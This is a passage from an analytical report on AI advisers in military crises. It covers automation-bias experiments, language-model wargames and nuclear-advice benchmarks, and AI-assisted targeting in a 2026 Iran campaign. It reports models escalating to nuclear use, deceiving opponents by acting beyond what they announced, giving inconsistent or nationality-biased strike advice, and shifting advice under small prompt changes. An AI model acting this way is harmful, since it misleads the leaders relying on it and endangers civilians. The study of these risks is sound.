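Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a real headquarters if the description were accurate. In the experiment, however, the two advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a label, and a vendor's claims about its product could affect them in the same way.

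The results also give a rough measure of how much control the adviser gained. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted participants' first answers in about half of the rounds, whatever their skill. If nearly all the changed answers moved toward the advice, the public followed it in about 46% of disagreements and the cadets in about 28%. These figures correspond roughly to the agreement parameter in Gans's model. The adviser had real authority over between a quarter and a half of the disputed decisions, even though participants knew only one sentence about it.

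### Is it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may protect people from automation bias, but they leave the cause open. The comparison group is one reason for caution. The cadets all attend one American academy, West Point, while the public sample comes from nine countries, and the adjusted figures don't correct for country. They do correct for gender (72% of the cadets were male, compared with 43% of the public sample). People also choose to apply to West Point, and the academy selects among them, so the cadets may have been less prone to automation bias before their training began.

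The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. The first argument is sound for this task, but the second is weaker, because chatbots came into wide use in those three years and many people have since seen one give a confident but wrong answer. The researchers accept that wider exposure explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

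Adjusting for AI knowledge did not remove the gap between the groups. But that adjustment relied on questions about things like translation apps, robots and film recommendations, with none about whether the person had ever seen an AI make something up. A new public sample from 2025 would show how much of the difference is due to the date. Testing cadets in their first week and again after their AI classes would reveal more about the effect of the training.

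### Did people really reject good advice?

In the last row of the table, both groups seem to have rejected correct advice more than 40% of the time. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and conclude that whatever makes cadets better at resisting wrong advice does not make them better at accepting correct advice.

The figure cannot support that conclusion. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so if people had refused good advice in 45% of all rounds, they would have refused it roughly nine times out of ten. The count more likely includes people who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree, and kept their answer. The totals fit this explanation, since 516 and 1,592 are about what one would expect for all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate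 distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would count only the rounds in which a participant was wrong and the AI offered the right answer.

The same coding would also hide errors that the AI confirmed. If a participant misidentified an aircraft and the AI agreed, the participant would count as having correctly rejected bad advice because they did not switch. Such errors may be the more dangerous kind in a crisis. In 1973 Israel's leaders already thought war unlikely, and their intelligence chief's estimate mainly gave them a reason to keep thinking so.

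Real cases of algorithm aversion are also harder to identify than they seem. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example, saying its crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. But the crew believed they were reporting what Aegis showed.

### The aircraft was always on the screen

Kahn and colleagues point out that their experiment tests errors of commission but not errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not observe what people do when a system they rely on gives no advice.

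This experiment leaves out much of how an adviser can influence a decision. Every participant saw the aircraft before hearing the advice and could check one against the other in the easy rounds, whereas a president usually sees only the advice. In the Gulf of Tonkin crisis, the equivalent of the aircraft picture would have been the report about the damaged boats under tow, and there is no evidence that it reached Johnson. An experiment that always shows people the evidence can measure how they respond to a recommendation, but not what happens when an adviser filters the evidence. This one also could not measure the effects of timing, because the advice always arrived immediately after the first answer.

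The hard rounds were a little closer to a leader's situation, since one of the three features was hidden and participants could not be sure of the right answer. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in these rounds. But they could see that something was covering part of the aircraft, while a leader reading a brief has no such sign that information is missing. Enke's experiment with missing numbers found that people reason much better about a gap when something on the screen marks it.

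### Written reasons

A language model can also give reasons for its advice, but an experiment with 228 evaluators suggests that reasons can make people less likely to check the advice. Regulators and buyers often ask for reasons as a safeguard, hoping that officials who read them will notice bad reasoning.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run with MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. In it, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 real proposals for improving access to health care deserved a closer look. They could check some of the criteria against facts, while others called for judgement. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

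Evaluators with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. On matters of judgement, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as volunteers. The rationale made no difference on factual criteria. GPT-4 had generated the rationale as plausible text, in the same way as its verdict, and not as a record of how it had reached that verdict.

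The findings on decision quality changed between versions of the research. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it, and that rationales brought no further improvement. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the journalist Heather Wright (2026) quotes a later version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In that version, rationales led evaluators to reject many more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, rationales made evaluators more compliant but did not improve their decisions more than a bare recommendation did.

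*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the software company Okoone, reports that, overall, evaluators who had not seen the AI's verdict agreed with it 54% of the time, while those who had seen it agreed about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. The advice therefore produced agreement in about 46% of the cases in which evaluators would otherwise have disagreed with the AI, a share similar to the public's in the aircraft test. The rationale raised compliance mainly on judgements that evaluators could not check and with recommendations to reject.

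Screening start-up proposals is very different from deciding whether to strike a missile brigade. The study used the opinion of four experts as its standard of quality, since nobody knew which proposals would succeed, and GPT-4 is several generations old. But the distinction between facts and judgement applies directly to intelligence. Israeli officers could count 850 Syrian tanks in photographs, but they misjudged why the tanks were there, and a fluent explanation is most persuasive on that kind of question.

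An AI's reasons can help when readers can test them. Lane and colleagues tracked mouse movements and found that evaluators who spent more effort on the AI's factual objections overrode them more often, especially when they had a rationale to examine. But it is difficult to get people to make that effort. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of people deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a hospital rota. Participants liked the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted. Participants looked more at the explanation and less at the rota, which was the evidence they needed to check.

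### What officers and experts say about AI

Opinion surveys are easier to run than behavioural experiments, and they reach more senior people. In 2025, Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment conducted in the US military. Respondents in a conjoint experiment judge a series of hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, which shows which features affect their answers. Kahn and colleagues cite it together with an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and describe the military respondents in this research as trusting of AI in theory but conservative about how to use and supervise it.

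The West Point cadets gave similar answers. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people. In the public sample, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of civilian practitioners about AI in military operations, intelligence, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the results, says respondents expressed urgent concern about catastrophic risks, the integration of AI with nuclear weapons, and governments' lack of preparation. The institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The nonprofit's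 involvement is no reason to doubt the answers, but the 111 respondents may not be typical of the profession.

This doesn't show how the same people would act with an AI's recommendation in front of them and ten minutes to decide. The West Point study allows a direct check, because participants answered questions about their trust in AI and also took the test. After controlling for other differences between participants, the researchers found that stated trust did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Officials who say in a survey that AI needs close supervision may therefore supervise it no better than anyone else.

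### From the cadet to the cabinet

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft recognition partly because fairly junior personnel do it, not people in the White House. Their results, and those from West Point, therefore apply best to the analyst or watch officer who works with the software directly. For that group the results are encouraging, since a trained young officer who can see the raw data will probably catch more of an AI's mistakes than an untrained person of the same age.

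The results are a poor guide to how a minister would behave, partly because the participants always knew whether their adviser was a person or a machine. In 2026, when an American analyst used a chatbot to write the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, the commanders who received it thought they were reading a colleague's work, so they could show neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

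The participants also had no history with their adviser, and they never learned during the ten test rounds whether its advice had been right. A leader may have had months of accurate briefings. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Eli Zeira's correct forecast in May 1973 had a similar effect on his superiors in October. If this holds for AI advisers, people will be more likely to miss a mistake as the systems improve, although there will also be fewer mistakes.

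Senior officials may defer to AI less than cadets do. In the nine-country survey, people who had done well on the practice task were less willing to change their answers for an AI, and most people who reach high office have a long record of trusting their own judgement. They would then reject some good advice as well as some bad. But the survey participants had just received feedback on their skill at the same task, and a prime minister's confidence in a new kind of crisis may be based on much less evidence.

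An organisation can also make individual judgement irrelevant. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them. Strategic Air Command had such a procedure in 1980. Its duty officer had to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, so testing him for automation bias would not have helped predict what he would do.

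### An experiment on missing information

Researchers could test filtering with the ten reports from the earlier example. Officers and officials would take the leader's role, with the same 30% prior chance of attack and the same four reports for an attack and six against. The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups.

| Group | What the AI's briefing contains | What participants know about other reports |
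|---|---|---|
| Full | All ten reports | Nothing is missing |
| Cut | The four that point to attack | Nothing |
| Marked | The same four | Six more exist, and a link opens them |
| Complete four | The same four | No others exist, which in this group's scenario is true |

All participants would estimate the chance of attack and then choose whether to strike. The difference between the full and cut groups would measure the effect of filtering. A participant who reasons correctly should put the chance of attack at 16% in the full group and 68% in the group for which only four reports exist. If the cut group also answers about 68%, its members have not considered that anything might be missing. The marked group would show whether one line of text is enough to correct this, and how many people open the link with only a few minutes to decide.

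Testing the effect of timing requires a separate comparison in which all participants get the same information. In a 15-minute exercise, half might get the six contrary reports after two minutes and half after twelve. Some in the later group would have ordered the strike before the reports arrived, and the researchers could count how many called it off.

Researchers would measure errors of omission by having participants watch a live feed of aircraft while an AI flagged most of the threats and missed a few. A second group would watch the same feed without AI. If the group with AI overlooked more of the unflagged threats, the difference would measure the harm from relying on its alerts. In some sessions the researchers could switch the alerts off without telling participants and time how long it took anyone to ask whether the system was running, a question Moshe Dayan never asked about Israel's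 listening devices.

The main obstacle is finding enough people. If 30% of the full group and 50% of the cut group ordered a strike, the researchers would need about 90 people in each group, or 360 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the number of cadets who took part at West Point. Running each person through several scenarios would not solve the problem. Once participants discovered that a briefing had left something out, they would look for gaps in the next one, so the researchers could use only the first scenario to measure how unsuspecting readers respond. Armed forces could overcome the shortage by building the test into command exercises that their senior officers already attend, provided the organisers explained the deception afterwards.

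## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

The aircraft tests show how people respond to an AI's advice, but not what a language model would recommend in a crisis. A model may lean towards force or restraint even if no one has tried to influence it, and whoever relies on the model inherits that leaning. Researchers look for these leanings in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where players choose actions and a referee or program works out the consequences.

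### The first wargames, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, took turns running eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that another team got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025.

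Those simulations had no human players, so they could not show whether officials would have been calmer. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Both groups recommended rules of engagement and then, after a second briefing, a response. The models agreed with the experts on many decisions but tended to be more aggressive, and the models' choices changed with the wording of the scenario. In an essay for the Carnegie Council (2024), an ethics institute, the researchers describe one model that became more likely to open fire when they told it to avoid friendly casualties. Firing first can protect friendly forces, but a commander giving that instruction would probably not intend it.

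### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had 1,944 warheads and a young president who worried about looking weak. The other had 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable premier of humble origins. Payne based the two sides loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

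On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, and each had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions, so they had to judge each option's relative severity from the wording. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that escalated the action by one to three steps.

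| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of threatening enemy cities | 64% of games | 36% | 29% |
| Chose all-out nuclear war | Never | Never | Once |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it also counts threats to destroy cities, which rank above limited strikes on the scale. But the models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool. Payne told a reporter that they were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026)). No model chose any of the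 eight concessions among the 30 options. The mildest step any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. A LessWrong forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes Payne's paper for describing GPT as willing to go that far. The criticism is fair, although Payne explains the accidents elsewhere.

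### What a deadline changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40 turns. Claude won every open-ended game against its rivals but only 33% of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline.

Claude behaved much the same in open-ended games and games with a deadline, typically going as far as threatening the enemy's cities. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. With a deadline, it typically went further, peaking between threatening cities and issuing a final warning. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and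 won outright.

Payne suspects that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 to avoid answers that people judge harmful, which made it reluctant to escalate until a deadline meant that restraint would lead to certain defeat. Nobody outside the company can confirm this. The game's rules may be a simpler explanation. Each game ended at its deadline and the side with more territory won, so an attack in the last turns left the opponent little time to retaliate, whereas a real leader would still have to deal with the enemy afterward.

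The scenarios with deadlines also had stories that could lead a model to escalate even without a time limit. In one, whichever side struck first would probably survive, and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the model's government faced destruction and the model had to consider all options. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a scenario about mining permits that expired after 15 turns, which mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there and won both, but two games are very few. Even across the whole tournament, if deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a swing as large as either model's about 6% of the time.

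### Winning a game and advising a leader

The win rates are weak evidence of how good an adviser each model would be. On every turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A leader who answered artillery fire with sanctions would lose ground each time, and deaths did not count in deciding the winner. Kennedy's preference for a blockade over an air strike is the kind of restraint that loses territory in this game. The models also bluffed, and once nuclear weapons were involved, Claude often went further than it had announced. But the rules encouraged deceiving an opponent, so this behavior is not evidence that the models would deceive a leader they were advising.

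Payne argues that language models' reasoning matters because governments already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. He does not propose letting the models make nuclear decisions.

Forecasting is the part of his experiment closest to an adviser's work. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points, less than the gap between threatening a nuclear strike and carrying one out. GPT-5.2 was nearly as accurate but tended to expect milder actions than its opponents took. In games with a deadline, good forecasters could be badly wrong. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, but GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes. An adviser who gave a president Gemini's forecast could do great harm without recommending anything. Eli Zeira's 1973 estimate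 failed similarly because he relied on a pattern in Egypt's behaviour that had held until then.

### Asking for advice directly

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), researchers told eight models that each was "an advisor on nuclear decision-making" and asked for a recommendation. They wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, which Payne had also used, and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne's.

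In each simulated crisis, the eight models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Picking at random would have given 40%. No model recommended actually using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of answers, and Claude never did.

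These advisers look much more restrained than Payne's leaders. The comparison is rough, because a model answering a single question faces no opponent who keeps escalating and has no territory to lose. But GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so newer models cannot explain the whole difference, and the way people set up the task appears to matter a great deal.

The recommendations also depended on which country the models were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option in an average of 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. They also have no answers from human experts to the same questions that would show whether 10% is high or low.

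The same model often changed its advice when the researchers repeated a question.

| Model | Same advice all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% of crisis questions | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

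Varying answers give an aide a new way to filter advice. For about a quarter of the crisis questions, someone who asked five times would get at least one answer that recommended a nuclear threat or strike and at least one that did not. The aide could forward whichever he preferred, and the leader would receive the model's unedited recommendation. If she saw all five, she would know that the model's recommendations were inconsistent.

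Gemini changed its answer least but recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of crisis answers, so a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one.

The research was a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which builds planning software for the American military. Scale AI therefore has a commercial interest in how people see these systems, but the researchers published their questions and the models' answers. Scale AI's announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

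### Newer models and the choice of supplier

There is less evidence on the latest models. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test from November. A model led a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians, and it could stop the attack only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States.

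A few dozen runs of one dilemma are weak evidence about advice in general. Fitoussi also found that the pattern did not appear in Opus 5.5 and was weaker in Haiku 5.5, two other models from the same company. An agency could therefore test one model, buy a related one and get different advice.

The choice of supplier also matters. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and counted how often they chose to attack civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A procurement officer may make that choice years before a crisis without considering how it could affect targeting.

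Nobody can yet explain the differences well. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-led nuclear states and argue that the source of the escalation is still unknown. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform crisis decisions without an auditable case that the wargame is safe to rely on.

### Fewer than fifty words

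The main reply to these warnings is that users can easily change a model's leanings. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reran the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be harder to restrain than the models officials would use.

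With the original instructions, the countries' average escalation score was 6.37. Elbaum and Panter then told the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the score by 57%, to 2.76. The countries had taken about six nuclear actions in ten games, and now they took none. A similar instruction to balance objectives against risks cut the score by 28%. Making the model's output less random cut it by up to 48%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

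Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The Council on Foreign Relations article *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025), which cites the experiment as its own "counter-study", calls some of the safety warnings overblown. The experiment shows that models with no such instructions are a poor guide to how a carefully configured system would behave. But it covered only one model and one starting scenario, and even with the best instruction the countries escalated over the 14 days. It also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so one that conceded everything could have scored very well.

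Restraint is not always the safer advice either. In the experiment, the instruction to de-escalate cut military posturing by more than 40%. Calling up Israel's reserves in October 1973 would probably have counted as posturing, so an AI adviser with that instruction might have given Golda Meir another reason to delay the call-up.

If 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, whoever writes them has considerable real authority over the advice. That person may be a contractor or a junior official, and the leader may never see the text. Prompts can also increase escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland. All of them escalated more when prompts emphasised coercion, while prompts that stressed international law and Greenlanders' right to self-determination brought escalation back down almost to its usual level.

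Small changes in wording affect some models' advice more than others'. In some crisis questions, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek's share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points, and the shares for GPT-5.2 and GLM each rose by about four. The other five models showed no significant change. Any real briefing might include other people's opinions like these, so an aide could shift the advice without changing the system's instructions.

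In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, the leader knows how often the adviser's alarm is wrong and can allow for it. A leader who does not know about an instruction given to the software cannot allow for its effect. But someone else can read the software's instructions because they exist as text, which is an advantage over a human adviser such as Zeira, whose reasons for confidence nobody could have inspected in this way.

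### Could an AI adviser break up groupthink?

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to settle on one view and stop looking for objections. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, suggest that an AI adviser could help by arguing against the plan a group prefers or by pointing out options it has missed. This might also counter anchoring, the tendency to fixate on the first option heard. In October 1962 the first option was an air strike, and Kennedy's advisers needed days of argument to move away from it. A program also would not withhold unwelcome advice for fear of dismissal, as an analyst might.

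Chivvis and Kavanagh, then both at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, based their article on a workshop about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant that would propose military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The assistant became one more source of advice to weigh, which would slow a decision but might improve it.

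The same assistant could make groupthink worse if people trusted it too much. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since junior analysts might hesitate to contradict either. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that builds the system could gain influence, and that the Defense Department has the most money to build one. The department's influence would matter more if the system learned mainly from its documents. Schub found that Pentagon advisers gave presidents less political information than diplomats did and sounded more certain. A system trained mainly on the department's documents might do the same.

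The workshop showed what experts expect of an AI adviser, but the assistant was imaginary. A small test of real models was less encouraging. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) compares the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to four requests for advice, written by a researcher, with the answers a good adviser might give. In one request, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development because its safety team has noticed worrying behaviour, although two rivals are rumoured to be carrying on. The researcher thought a good adviser would point out that the rumours might be wrong, look for options between pausing and continuing, and ask who else should be involved. The models mostly analysed the dilemma in detail as the executive had described it, and rarely questioned how the decision was being made.

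The researcher spent only a couple of days on this, was the only judge of the answers and included no military cases. Still, the weakness would be serious in a crisis. In October 1962, an adviser that answered the question as posed would have helped McNamara plan his very large air strike on Cuba, instead of challenging its size as Bundy did.

Models can suggest other options when the question allows them. Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked for an alternative. The models chose "None of the above" in 12 of 64 answers about crises and in 14 of 24 about arms control, where the original questions had offered only cooperating or refusing. All 14 arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

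## AI target lists in Iran, Gaza and Somalia

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American officers planned air strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that included the language model Claude. The platform had no authority to attack anything, but it identified possible targets for officers, ranked them and reduced the time officers needed for each.

### From a yellow box to a strike

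Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, started in April 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to Lawfare, a start-up received $120,000 to train a program for the demonstration that won Maven approval, and the program put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Google joined the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

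According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the current Maven system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software searches the live images and puts a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts are responsible for checking the label. A user can turn the box into a proposed target with a few clicks. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief described the procedure as "left click, right click, left click". The software ranks the aircraft and weapons within reach, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks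 one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

The system also suggested hundreds of targets for the Iran campaign, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's summary of reports in The Washington Post and The Guardian. It recommends weapons based on stocks and past results, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

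Claude is one component of this. Users can question a language model in ordinary English, upload documents for it to analyse and build assistants that run on it. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, said such models can find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

Reports disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets in Iran. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Washington Post's sources, quoted on the blog skybrian-links, said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested the targets. These may be two descriptions of the same work. Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.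 But even a summary of a building's file can determine whether an officer notices a reason to spare the building.

A person still approves the target, but Palantir representatives said much of the rest of the process can run automatically, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*. In one example, the software sent a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to release the missile. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

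### What the military gains

The military's case for Maven starts with the volume of data. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to examine the images its satellites took in a day. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it, or about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift. An assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven could match the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell of more than 2,000 people.

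Speed can also protect the side that has it. One person familiar with the Iran campaign told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an interview in which Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation that AI had "really driven".

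These arguments include little evidence about accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then. Commanders can use the time it saves to have analysts think longer about each target or to process more targets. In Iran they certainly processed more, and CSIS puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven.

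### A thousand targets in a day

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran, which reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They cite a Washington Post report for the first figure. As summarised in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), that report said only that the military used the system to help it strike 1,000 targets in a day, and the Post's sources credited the software with "hundreds" of targets. Kane and Chaudhry's figure seems to conflate the two. The Pentagon has not published what share of the first day's targets came from the software.

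Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, or one day's work for about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. A large command can find that many people, so half an hour per target was feasible. But nobody outside the military knows how many reviewers there were, and some of the relevant teams were very small. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

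| People, each working 12 hours | Working time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (the 2003 targeting cell) | 24 hours |
| 42 | 30 minutes |
| 20 (the cell in the army exercises) | 14 minutes |
| 10 (CENTCOM's civilian-harm team before the cuts) | 7 minutes |
| 1 (the same team after the cuts) | 43 seconds |

Much of the reviewing probably took place before the day of the strikes, although all of this assumes it happened that day. Former military leaders told Albergotti that fixed sites such as bases usually come from a list that the United States has built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers then check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With two days for that final check, about ten people working round the clock could spend half an hour on each target. Albergotti adds that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving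 targets, so AI may have played little part in identifying many of the first day's targets.

If each target took one strike, the campaign averaged about 324 strikes a day after the first day, a third of the opening rate. This slowdown fits the account in which planners began with a stock of prepared targets and then had to find new ones, but a shortage of weapons or a change of orders could also explain it.

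Preparing target lists early gives the information time to go out of date. If one site in 200 has become civilian since anyone last updated its file, a list of 1,000 targets contains five such sites. A reviewer who has only the old files will miss all five, whether he spends 43 seconds on each target or a whole day.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October, but its damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility within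 a week, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

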